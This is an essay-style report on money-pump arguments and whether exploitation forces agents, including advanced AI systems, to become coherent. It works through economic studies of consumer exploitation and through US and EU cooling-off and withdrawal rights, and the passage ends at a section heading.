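# Consumer protection law and institutions as substitutes for individual coherence

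## The claim that exploitation forces agents to become coherent

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences and choices fit together, across options and over time, so that an observer could describe them as the pursuit of one consistent set of aims. Economists and philosophers have long argued that an agent whose preferences clash will accept trades that leave it poorer, and will keep losing money until it becomes consistent or has nothing left. Consumer protection law (rules on fraud, refunds, cancellation and the duties of professionals) mostly limits what buyers' mistakes cost them without trying to change the buyers. If it succeeds, an inconsistent agent may never need to become coherent. This possibility matters for AI as well as for shoppers, because several writers have used the argument from losses to predict how advanced machines will behave.

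### A money pump in dollars

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent prefers to make at each step but that together leave it with a sure loss. The standard example starts from preferences that form a cycle. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosopher's study of how far such arguments reach, opens with a case set in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers the grander title when the salaries differ by $500 but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

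The dean charges the recruit $20 to replace A with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A. The recruit now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. Eighty-four rounds would cost more than the full professor's salary for the year. Nobody lied to the recruit, who preferred each new contract to the one it replaced. The scheme only requires that someone who strictly prefers one thing to another will pay at least a little to get it.

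A recruit who knew all three offers in advance could do better by reasoning backwards from the last one. Anyone holding B will pay to return to A, so moving from C to B means ending up with A and fewer dollars. The recruit prefers C to that, and therefore pays once, takes C and stops.

Gustafsson answers by putting the payment first. Suppose that the agent holds A and the seller announces three offers in order: pay a small fee to keep A, swap A for B, or swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. At the last offer the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. At the second it would take B, since it prefers B to the C that would follow. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and the agent prefers A less a small fee to B. So it pays the fee, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. With further adjustments Gustafsson raises the fee above a million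 dollars. Foresight is therefore not a complete defence, but the trap is now more elaborate, because the agent must know every offer beforehand and believe that the seller will stick to the announced order.

Preferences can clash without running in a circle. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), builds a pump from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles. Most people take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. Yet the second choice is just the first with a coin flip in front of it, where one side of the coin pays nothing. Let a switch decide which gamble the person will face, and set it to the safe one. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the risky gamble. If the coin falls well, the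 sure million is back in view and the person pays another penny to move the switch back. Two cents have gone and the switch is where it started. (If the coin falls badly, the first penny bought nothing either.)

### From pumps to predictions about machines

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) uses arguments of this kind to predict how AIs will behave. He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources without any benefit by the system's own standards. He argues that a system with no vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility, like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights the numbers by how probable the outcomes are, and takes the action with the highest total. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove every vulnerability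 it finds, so Omohundro expects the textbook theory to fit machines better than it has ever fitted people.

Omohundro's example of a creature that cannot rewrite itself is a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not corrected the mistake because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) makes the same point about markets, where competitors put pressure only on weaknesses they are already exploiting. A self-improving machine would also look for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind that talk, lists striving towards rational economic behaviour among the tendencies that advanced AI of any design will show unless something counteracts them.

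Yudkowsky's version is more guarded. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, since nobody can consider every possibility. But he argues that if a machine is so capable that people never see it defeat its own purposes, it will look to them like a maximiser of expected utility, even if it does defeat them in ways people can't detect.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) breaks the argument into premises, which makes it easier to see where it might fail. The paper starts from the mathematical result that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences satisfy four conditions.

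- Completeness: between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: its preference between two options survives when someone mixes each with the same chance of a third.
- Continuity: a high enough chance of the best outcome makes up for a small enough risk of the worst.

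Suppose that violating any of these exposes an agent to a money pump, that developers work hard to make their systems competent, and that selection (the process by which some agents or traits survive and others drop out) favours the competent ones. Exploitable systems should then become rare, and those that remain should maximise expected utility.

Bales finds that the first supposition fails for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That looks foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the completeness condition, arguing that an artificial agent can leave some pairs of options unranked without exposing itself to a money pump. Bales suspects that Thornley is wrong, and he thinks the argument could be reworked to do without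 continuity. His more serious objection is to the second supposition, that capable systems will avoid exploitation.

### What an exploiter needs

Bales points out that an agent gains nothing from immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation. For inconsistent preferences to cost an agent money, somebody must know what those preferences are, want to take advantage of them, and be able to trade on them. An AI with circular preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral to offer. Bales grants that an agent can also waste its resources without being exploited, as the bird at the bumper does. But such cases justify removing only the inconsistencies that ordinary events are likely to set off, so the case for removing all of them depends on adversaries.

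Coherence also protects an agent from much less than the word "unexploitable" suggests, because an adversary who finds that no money pump will work can turn to fraud. Money-pump exploitation is loss caused by the pattern of an agent's own preferences, without lies or threats. Ordinary exploitation is loss caused by deception, pressure, or another party's better information or bargaining power, and it can happen to a fully coherent agent. Bales's examples of ordinary exploitation include fraudsters who give their victims false information, employers who use their economic power, and investors who know the stock market better than the people they trade with. A buyer whose preferences satisfy all four conditions will still pay for an unnecessary repair if the mechanic lies convincingly.

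Making an agent coherent also takes effort that could have gone into teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more. Checking preferences against one another takes computation, and it takes more as the agent's picture of the world becomes more detailed. The agent also has to give up some of its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has to drop one of the three to become consistent. If it drops the preference for C over A, it will then pay to swap C for A, even though it originally preferred C.

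Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, and he notes in passing that company boards thrive under voting rules that can produce circular preferences. He still accepts a weaker claim, that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems some way towards coherence, especially in situations they often face or where somebody is trying to exploit them. He also leaves open whether AI systems would exploit one another more readily than people do, since an adversary might obtain a system's source code, which would give it much of the knowledge of preferences that human exploiters usually lack.

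His reply seems right as an objection to the sweeping forecast, but it doesn't establish how strong the push towards coherence is in the weaker claim, and that push could be anything from overwhelming to negligible. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, calls this push coherence pressure, the incentive or selection effect that moves an agent towards coherence because inconsistency leads to losses. According to the paper, the pressure changes an agent that nobody else is altering only if several conditions hold. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in the relation between many preferences and not be visible in any one of them. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The loss must lead the agent to reform, rather than to reason that a string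 of good trades cannot have a bad result. The agent must also be able to alter its own preferences. Similar conditions apply when someone else, such as a developer, alters the agent.

Grace thinks that some pressure generally exists. It may be, she adds, so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

### Inconsistent people who keep their money

Human beings are the obvious test of this claim, since they have long traded with one another and psychologists have extensively documented their inconsistencies, such as the Allais choices and preference reversals. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig work through what a preference reversal could cost in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). A person offered two lottery tickets chooses the safer one, but sets a selling price of $3 on it and $5 on the riskier one. A trader can sell this person the risky ticket for $5, exchange it for the safe one, which the person prefers,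 and buy that back for $3. The person has then lost $2 and holds no ticket.

Strictly circular preferences like the dean's may be less common. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) asked people to make the same choices between gambles more than once, to separate real circular preferences from mistakes. Few participants repeated an intransitive pattern, and the data were consistent with everyone having transitive preferences. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used lotteries designed to produce circular preferences, and report intransitive choices that they do not attribute to noise. Circular preferences therefore probably exist, but they are harder to find than other kinds of inconsistency, which are easy to produce.

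Examples of people ruined by money pumps are even harder to find. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature and reviewed 107 articles, but found no demonstration that circular choices had exposed anyone to continual exploitation. In a forum post called *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an amateur reports thinking about the question for months and finding only near misses.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they violate, but only four tested whether the reversals cost participants anything. Their search also used a strict definition of a money pump, which excludes a buyer who loses a few dollars through inconsistency in each of many unrelated purchases. Still, few people lose everything through inconsistency, and if it regularly emptied people's bank accounts, somebody would presumably have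 noticed.

There are several possible explanations, and they can all be true together. Exploiters may be scarce. *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2016 blog essay, argues that most of the parties who ask about our preferences are neutral or cooperative, and compares fear of money pumps to staying indoors for fear of attack. People may also avoid exploitation through foresight, either by reasoning backward as the recruit does or by following a simpler rule, mentioned in the same essay, of refusing to trade further once they notice they are trading in a circle. Competition among sellers may make exploitation unprofitable, and a theorem gives conditions under which competition prevents money pumps. Finally, protective institutions such as courts, regulators, banks and rating systems may absorb losses that would otherwise fall on inconsistent people.

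### Counting what protection takes away

A protective institution can deter exploitation, as when the threat of prison stops a swindler from trying. It can reverse a loss by undoing the trade and returning the money. It can also shift the loss by making someone else pay, such as a bank that must reimburse a defrauded customer. The residual loss is whatever the exploited agent still bears afterwards.

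For coherence pressure the residual loss is the part that counts, since an agent has little financial reason to reform on account of money that it gets back. The following formula is this report's own device for keeping track of it, and comes from none of the works above:

yearly gain from becoming coherent = (1 − d)(1 − r)qL − c

Here q is the number of exploitation attempts a year, and L is the loss from each one that succeeds. Institutions deter a share d of attempts and reverse or shift a share r of the remaining loss. The variable c is what an agent gives up each year to be coherent, which includes the effort, computation and preferences on Bales's list.

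Suppose an agent faces ten attempts a year to exploit it, each for $50, and becoming coherent would cost it $150 a year. Without protection it would lose $500, so becoming coherent would leave it $350 better off. If institutions deter 60% of the attempts and recover half of what the rest take, four attempts succeed and take $200, of which the agent gets $100 back. It then loses only $100, so becoming coherent would leave it $50 worse off.

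Neither protection alone would have removed the agent's incentive to become coherent. With these figures, the incentive disappears once the remaining loss falls to 30% of the original $500. Deterrence without any recovery would therefore have to stop 70% of attempts, but if 60% are already deterred, recovering a quarter of the remaining losses is enough. With both protections at their original levels, the incentive returns once the loss per attempt exceeds $75, and at $500 per attempt the agent gains $850 a year by becoming coherent.

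q should include only money-pump attempts, because those are the ones coherence would defeat. A lying mechanic costs a coherent customer as much as an incoherent one, so including fraud losses in q would overstate what the customer gains by becoming coherent. The formula combines reversed and shifted losses in r because the agent gets its money back either way. But reversing a trade takes away the exploiter's profit, while reimbursement by a bank may leave the exploiter with the money and the bank with the loss. A positive result shows only that an agent has a reason to change. Under Grace's conditions, it must also notice the inconsistency and be able to do something about it.

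## How sellers profit from inconsistent consumers, and what competition prevents

People who never lose everything through inconsistency may still often lose a little. Supermarket records give one way to estimate how much sellers could take. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used checkout data on 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that stocking up on a bargain would not look like a change in preferences, and then searched for choices that no fixed set of preferences could explain.

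A made-up household shows how purchases can be inconsistent. In March coffee costs $3 and cereal $2, and the household buys four packs of coffee and one of cereal for $14. In April the prices swap, and it buys one pack of coffee and four of cereal, again for $14. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $11. The household therefore paid $3 extra for the coffee-heavy basket in March, then $3 extra for the cereal-heavy one in April.

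Someone who knew this in advance could buy the coffee basket at April's prices and sell it to the household at March's, then buy the cereal basket at March's prices and sell it at April's, making $3 on each. In general, if a household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the profit is p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x). The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the household spent on the two baskets, here $6 out of $28, or 21%.

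In the real data, 396 of the 494 households were inconsistent at least once, but the average index was only about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. The median number of clashes was two, out of 325 possible pairs of periods. The index counts spending in both periods of a pair, so a trader who exploited both clashes would have made about $50 from a household that spent about $5,500 on food over the two years.

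Even this may be too high, because the records show shelf prices and shoppers with coupons paid less. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors the size of the coupon discounts could explain the clashes, and could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. The test is designed to favour that answer, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its size before it could no longer explain about 5% of the clashes. The index was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

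The economists stress that the trader in this calculation is fictional, and they take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent households out of the market. My example also shows that he is fictional, since he would need April's coffee in March. The index therefore expresses the inconsistency as an amount of money, but it does not measure anything the households lost.

### Gym contracts and hidden fees

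Some businesses earn money from customers whose plans and actions don't match. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001, using the clubs' billing records and the cards that members handed in at the door. Members could pay by the month, by the year or by the visit. Those on a monthly contract costing more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Eighty per cent of monthly members would have spent less if they had paid by the visit. The average loss was about $600 of the $1,400 paid over a membership.

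Gym users predicted that they would visit 9.5 times a month, but the actual figure was 4.17. They didn't seem to have the self-knowledge that could make a flat fee sensible for a lazy person, who might buy it because it makes each extra visit free. Monthly members paid more than annual members for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to still be enrolled after a year. Those who did cancel waited more than two full months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

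Sellers can profit from hidden fees when buyers don't think about part of the price. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a Hewlett-Packard printer that cost $29.99 with its first cartridges. Printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost another $2,400 in ink, but in one survey only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the ink price per page when they bought. Hossain and Morgan found the same inattention in 80 eBay auctions they ran with different shipping charges. Average revenue, including shipping, was $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14 when it cost $3.99. In a later set of 76 iPod auctions, raising the shipping charge by a dollar raised revenue by $1.13 if buyers saw the charge only at checkout, and by 66 cents if it appeared at the top of the page.

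Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson built a model in 2006 that shows why an honest competitor may not win these customers by pointing out the fees. Suppose (the numbers are mine) that a bank account costs $100 a year to run and that charging fees adds nothing to the bank's costs. Half the customers are naive and run up $90 in fees they did not foresee, and the other half avoid the fees by taking $20 worth of trouble. Competition forces banks to break even, so they charge $55 for the account and collect an average of $45 per customer in fees. The naive customers pay $145, and the savvy ones pay $55 plus their trouble.

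Now a new bank opens, charges a flat $100, and explains to everyone what the old banks are doing. Naive customers who believe the explanation become savvy, and savvy customers are better off at the old banks, where an account costs them $75 in money and trouble. The new bank therefore spends money educating customers and gains no business. Laibson calls this the curse of education. The new bank would win customers only if the naive share at the old banks fell below about 22%, because the discount that naive customers pay for would then be worth less than the trouble of avoiding the fees. No bank in the example makes a profit, so competition is working as well as it can, and it passes the naive customers' money on to the savvy ones.

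### Why rival sellers stop a money pump

Competition does better against a true money pump. In Laibson's example, if you wrongly believe that eating an apple will save your life, you would pay $10 million for one, but the mistake costs you nothing because the market sells apples to everyone at the same price. If you believe that only one farmer's apples will save you, and the farmer knows it, the mistake will be expensive.

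His worked example concerns a person called Naif, who lives for three periods and cares about how much he consumes in each. Naif always gives the present full weight and each later period half weight. In period 1, periods 2 and 3 therefore matter equally to him, but once period 2 arrives, it matters twice as much as period 3. Naif doesn't foresee this change and believes in period 1 that he will go on treating periods 2 and 3 equally. Naif's satisfaction is ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) in period 1 and ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ in period 2, where c is the amount consumed and the logarithm makes each additional unit worth less than the one before.

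Naif starts with the right to consume 3 units in period 1, 2 in period 2 and 1 in period 3. A monopolist offers to exchange this for (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). Naif likes the new plan as much as the old one under the period 1 formula, because he values the smoother future, so he accepts. The monopolist keeps 0.17 units. In period 2 Naif has become impatient, and the monopolist offers to replace the remaining (1.46, 1.46) with (1.84, 0.92). Naif is again just willing to accept, and the monopolist keeps another 0.16 units. Naif ends up consuming less in every period than if he had refused to trade.

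| | One monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The monopolist profits by offering Naif the least he will accept. Competing traders could outbid one another and still make money until a unit given up in one period buys a whole unit in another. At that price, Naif's preferences are as inconsistent as before, but he can rearrange his six units without losing any. He moves half a unit from period 2 to period 3, changes his mind, and moves it back.

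Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they began with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The theorem covers time-separable preferences, meaning that what a person consumed yesterday does not alter how much they enjoy consuming today. It applies to people who change their minds over time, not to the professor in the dean's office, whose preferences ran in a circle. Part of the reasoning still carries over to him, because a rival dean could offer the same swaps for $19, another for $18, and so on down to the cost of the paperwork.

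A consumer who avoids a money pump can still be harmed. In Laibson's second example, the person starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) and trades in the same competitive market to (3, 2, 1). The total is still six units, so nobody has taken any from them. Yet by the formulas above, the person is worse off as judged in each of periods 1, 2 and 3. This happens even to someone who correctly predicts their own impatience, unless they can find a contract that binds them.

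### Where the protection runs out

Competition removes the seller's margin but not the cost of trading, so Naif's round trip under competition is harmless only if trading is free. If each trade costs him 0.05 units in fees, he ends 0.1 units poorer, which is a money pump again even though no trader has made an excess profit. Similarly, if the paperwork for each swap costs the professor $5, he loses $15 every time round, however many deans are bidding.

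A person who knew they would reverse the first trade would not pay for it. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of their paper, therefore conclude that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour. Even a monopolist gains less from consumers who predict their own behaviour correctly. If Naif had foreseen his impatience in period 2, the monopolist's most profitable plan that he would still accept would have left him with (3, 2, 1).

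Loans are a case where such errors are costly and competition does little about them. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes a model in which a borrower signs with one lender and repays in two later periods. The contract offers a cheap plan for repaying everything early, but also lets the borrower postpone for a large penalty. The borrower signs intending to repay early, but postpones when the first payment falls due because it looks more painful than it did in advance. The cheap plan is there to make the loan look inexpensive, and no borrower in the model follows it.

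Lenders set the penalty so that, when repayment is due, the borrower is only just willing to postpone. Anyone who underestimates their own impatience, even slightly, will therefore expect to stick to the cheap plan. Competition still holds lenders' profits at zero, so the extra repayments come back to borrowers as larger loans. But borrowers who think credit is cheap borrow too much, and by the time they learn otherwise, they are bound to one lender and rivals' offers can't help them. Borrowers who know exactly how impatient they are choose a contract with a single repayment schedule and do as well as possible.

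In other markets, competition returns little of the money to customers. Suppose a bank account costs $100 to run and brings in $250 of hidden fees from each naive customer. If all customers were naive, competing banks would pay people $150 to open one. But a bonus that large also attracts people who have no use for the account and will leave once they have the money. If they value the nuisance of doing so at $10, any bonus above $10 attracts them. If naive customers make up less than 44% of potential customers, the profit from them can't cover the losses on bonus hunters, so no bank offers more than $10. Naive customers then pay a net $240 for a service that costs $100, and the banks keep the $140 difference.

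Heidhues and colleagues call this a price floor, and remark that it reverses the usual role of arbitrage. People looking for easy money compete profits away in finance, but here sellers' fear of attracting them keeps profits up. The researchers think the condition probably holds in much of retail banking. By the figures they quote, German banks earned €2,560 a year per customer from securities transactions, so even on generous assumptions about costs, a bank would have to give each new customer more than €1,000 to return the profit. At the other extreme, competition between hotels can return minibar profits through cheaper rooms, because the minibar is a small part of the bill and nobody books a room merely to avoid the minibar.

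### Epstein's objection and Bar-Gill's reply

The legal scholar Richard Epstein thinks that arguments like these make too much of consumers' mistakes. In *Behavioral Economics*, Epstein (2006) accepts that people often make serious mistakes, but asks how long those mistakes can last in an open market. Suppose buyers believe a product is worth $25 when its true value and its cost are both $20. Sellers will undercut one another until the price is $20, even if no one corrects the buyers. Too many people will still buy the product, but Epstein doubts this will last, because a customer will tell their friends or the seller of a slightly different product will advertise the mistake.

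He adds that biases run in both directions. One buyer may overestimate how much they will use a printer while another underestimates it, and because sellers can't tell which is which, their best strategy may be to ignore biases altogether. Fraud law already addresses real dishonesty, as do disclosure rules such as the US Truth in Lending Act, which requires card issuers to present the main loan terms in a standard box.

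Bar-Gill, in *The Behavioral Economics of Consumer Contracts*, agrees with him about simple products with a single price. They disagree about how many products are like that, because sellers have a reason to split the price into parts when buyers make mistakes. In Bar-Gill's clearest example, a kitchen table costs $100 to make. One shop sells it for $100. Another charges $110 and offers a $20 mail-in rebate. Only half its customers will remember to claim the rebate, so it also receives $100 on average. Customers who are sure they will claim it see a price of $90 and go to the second shop. The first shop can't match that price without selling at a loss.

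The total has not gone up, so Epstein's argument holds on that point. But customers who forget the rebate now pay $110 while others pay $90, and someone who values the table at only $95 may buy it, forget the rebate, and end up $15 worse off.

Bar-Gill also thinks that such mistakes are harder to correct than Epstein supposes. A friend can warn you about a dangerous toaster but can't tell you how often you will pay your credit card bill late. If a seller pays to educate buyers about a flaw shared by the whole industry, and then fixes it in its own product, rivals will fix theirs too and win back those customers without having paid to educate them. A seller that expects this may never educate buyers at all. Whether mistakes survive therefore has to be settled market by market, and he finds no sign of a serious problem in prime mortgages.

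Credit card issuers earned their money from interest while customers paid attention to annual fees, then raised penalties when customers began to watch interest rates. In 1994 a late payment cost cardholders $12.52 on average, and by 2006 it cost them $35.05. In one issuer's experiment, customers preferred an introductory rate of 4.9% for six months to one of 7.9% for twelve, although those who took the shorter offer paid about $50 more interest over the year. Issuers kept moving charges to wherever customers were not looking, which would be hard to explain if customers' biases had no overall direction.

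The gym study also supports Bar-Gill. The gym industry was among the least concentrated in the United States, and DellaVigna and Malmendier found 97 clubs in the Boston area, 82 of which offered some way to pay by the visit. The cheaper option was on the same price list. Fraud law or better price disclosure would not have helped the members much, since they knew what the contract cost but were wrong about how often they would go.

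One of Epstein's arguments may count against him. He says savvy customers would defeat a scheme of cheap printers and expensive ink by taking printers from two suppliers and playing them off against each other. But those customers resemble the bonus hunters in the banking example. If there are enough of them, sellers will stop giving printers away, and buyers who do not think about ink will still pay full price for it but no longer get a free printer.

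### What is left for the law

The price-floor argument matters most for rules that cap hidden fees. Hotels would recover the money lost to a cap by raising the advertised price, as would the bank in the Gabaix and Laibson example, and this is the usual objection to caps. But where a floor is holding the advertised price up, sellers have no reason to raise it further. If a regulator cut the hidden fees in the price-floor example from $250 to $200, the bonus would stay at $10 and naive customers would save the whole $50. A cap can still do harm elsewhere. Heidhues and colleagues warn that limiting charges at cash machines may lead to fewer machines.

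For loans, the proposed rule would forbid large penalties for postponing small repayments and require a plain interest rate on whatever the borrower defers. Someone who slightly misjudges their own impatience would then pay only slightly more than they expected. The rule would also hurt some borrowers. Those who foresee their own behaviour may now get better terms at the expense of those who don't, as the savvy bank customers do. If the law abolished the hidden fees in the Gabaix and Laibson example, everyone would pay $100, which would save the naive customers $45 and cost the savvy ones $25.

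Bar-Gill and Ferrari (2010), in *Informing Consumers About Themselves*, propose a milder rule that would make sellers tell customers about the customers' own behaviour. A card issuer would have to tell each cardholder how much they had paid in late fees over the past year. Sellers who have long relationships with their customers often know this better than the customers do, but have little reason to volunteer it, since a customer may use it to switch to another seller.

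Very little of the money in these cases comes from a preference cycle like the professor's. Hidden fees are ordinary exploitation, since a bank customer who has never heard of a fee will pay it however consistent their preferences are. Gym members and borrowers are closer to the money-pump argument, because they want one thing in advance and another when the day comes, but they lose money mostly because they predict their own behavior wrongly. A gym member who expected to go four times a month could save money with the ten-visit pass without becoming any more consistent. If people learn anything from such losses, the easiest thing to learn is to predict themselves better, which doesn't require more coherent preferences.

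## Cooling-off periods and rights to withdraw

A gym member who regrets a contract is usually bound by it. For some purchases, however, the law gives buyers a few days to change their minds and get their money back. This is called a cooling-off period, or right to withdraw. The buyer first agrees to the purchase, perhaps with a salesperson in the living room, and can then reconsider it when calmer. The purchase becomes final only if the buyer doesn't cancel before the deadline.

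Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a visiting salesperson $400 for an air purifier, thinking it is worth $500. By the next day, the buyer thinks it is worth only $250. Without a right to cancel, they are $150 worse off by their own calmer judgment. If they can cancel, and sending the purifier back costs $20, they lose only the $20. The right to cancel therefore caps the buyer's loss at the cost of the return. If their valuation had fallen only to $390, they would keep the purifier and lose $10, because returning it would cost more.

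This buyer is also vulnerable to a real money pump. A trader could sell them the purifier for $400 in the evening, buy it back the next morning for a little over $250, and do the same again the following week. The buyer would willingly make both trades and lose almost $150 each time. A right to cancel stops this, because the buyer has no reason to sell the purifier for about $250 when the original seller has to refund $400.

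All of this assumes that the calmer judgment is the one that should count, and that it arrives before the deadline.

### The rules in the United States and the European Union

American legislators borrowed the cooling-off period from Britain in the 1960s, mainly with door-to-door sellers in mind. Customers find it harder to get away from a seller in their own home than in a shop, and in those days they could not check prices elsewhere while the seller waited. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, quotes a camera seller's script that Maryland's attorney general gave to Congress in 1968. The salesperson first asks for $9.97 a year, then says that customers dislike dragging out such a small payment and suggests paying $9.97 a month instead, so that the family will be finished in only 15 months.

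The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published its cooling-off rule in 1972. The rule's stated purpose, as reproduced in Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 429*, is to help people who have bought "something they do not want, do not need, or cannot afford". Under the current text, eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, sellers must tell buyers orally and in writing about the right to cancel, and must refund them within ten business days of receiving a cancellation. Sellers also may not sell the buyer's debt to a finance company until the fifth business day after the sale, when the right to cancel has normally expired. The FTC's guide for buyers lists many exclusions, including real estate, insurance and anything sold entirely online, by mail or by telephone.

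The EU's right is much broader. The Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) covers online and other distance sales as well as sales away from the trader's premises.

| | US door-to-door rule | EU right of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Three business days after the sale | 14 days after delivery of goods, or after the contract for services |
| Return costs | Seller collects the goods or pays for shipping | Buyer usually pays for shipping |
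| Used goods | Buyer must return them in substantially as good condition | Buyer pays for wear beyond what it takes to examine them |
| Seller gives no notice | FTC advises buyers to send their own letter within the three days | Buyer has up to 12 more months |

The starting point of the EU period matters as much as its length. The period starts when the goods arrive, so buyers can inspect them before deciding whether to withdraw. A US buyer may have to decide before delivery, and can then only reconsider the decision to buy. EU countries may extend the period from 14 to 30 days for sales made during unsolicited home visits.

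Some exceptions to the EU's right of withdrawal protect sellers from buyers who would use it strategically. The right does not cover goods whose price moves with financial markets, since a buyer could otherwise order gold, wait, and withdraw if the price fell. It also excludes custom-made and perishable goods, which a seller would struggle to resell.

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required online traders to offer a withdrawal function on their website or app. *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (Better Regulation, 2023) requires traders to label the function "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, display it prominently and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period. The Council of the European Union (2023) reasoned that leaving a contract should be no more burdensome than entering it. According to Heywood's *EU withdrawal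 buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19, 2026*, the buyer withdraws in one step and confirms in a second, and sellers based outside the EU must comply if they target EU consumers. Shortly before the deadline, Belgium had not published its draft national law, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*.

The right may become narrower for some digital services. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reported that the European Commission was considering "rebalancing" the right for streaming subscriptions. The Commission has since proposed a simplification directive together with its *Digital Fairness Act*. Any narrowing of the right needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and the 14-day right stands until then.

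### Who pays for returns

Many shops accept returns even when no law requires it. Suppose, for example, that a jacket costs an online shop $60 and competition keeps the price at cost. Nine buyers in ten find that it fits and value it at $100, while the tenth finds it useless. If the shop refuses returns, ten buyers pay $600 for jackets worth $900 to them, an average gain of $30 each. If it accepts returns and can resell the tenth jacket for $40 after handling costs, it needs only $560 from the nine who keep theirs, or $62.22 each. The average gain across all ten buyers rises to $34, so a shop that accepts returns will attract customers.

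Buyers who already know their size now pay $2.22 extra for a right they won't use. If the shop could get nothing for a returned jacket, the advantage would disappear. When the FTC reviewed its rule in 2009, the only merchant who objected sold fresh fish and complained that customers could cancel and keep the fish for free.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner analyse the right to withdraw as a trade-off between what buyers learn by having the goods and the value the goods lose in the meantime. If this trade-off varies from product to product, a single compulsory rule will suit some sales badly. The EU compromises by making buyers pay the return postage, which discourages careless orders but leaves buyers who sincerely regret a purchase with part of the loss.

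The purifier seller, by contrast, has no reason to offer a right to cancel, because the sale is profitable only if the buyer doesn't reconsider. The buyer wouldn't pay extra for the right either, because during the visit she feels sure that the purifier is worth $500. For this reason Horst Eidenmüller, another legal scholar, favours a compulsory right for doorstep sales but would let distance buyers choose whether to pay for one. This distinction seems right to me in principle, though a buyer who shops online late at night may be no calmer than one with a salesperson in the house.

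A compulsory right to withdraw can help even buyers whose preferences don't change. In a model by the economist Mark Armstrong, summarised in the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Consumer Protection* (2012), sellers who rush buyers to decide can cause higher prices and poorly suited purchases. A cooling-off period gives those buyers time to look elsewhere.

The right could also deter high-pressure selling altogether, but only if enough people use it. Suppose the purifier costs the seller $300 and each visit costs $40, so a completed sale earns $60. A cancelled sale loses the $100 margin and costs another $30 for collection and repackaging. If every customer resembles the buyer above and a share s of them cancel, the average profit per visit is 60 − 130s dollars. High-pressure selling becomes unprofitable when more than about 46% cancel. If 2% cancel, the seller still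 makes $57.40 a visit.

### How seldom buyers cancel

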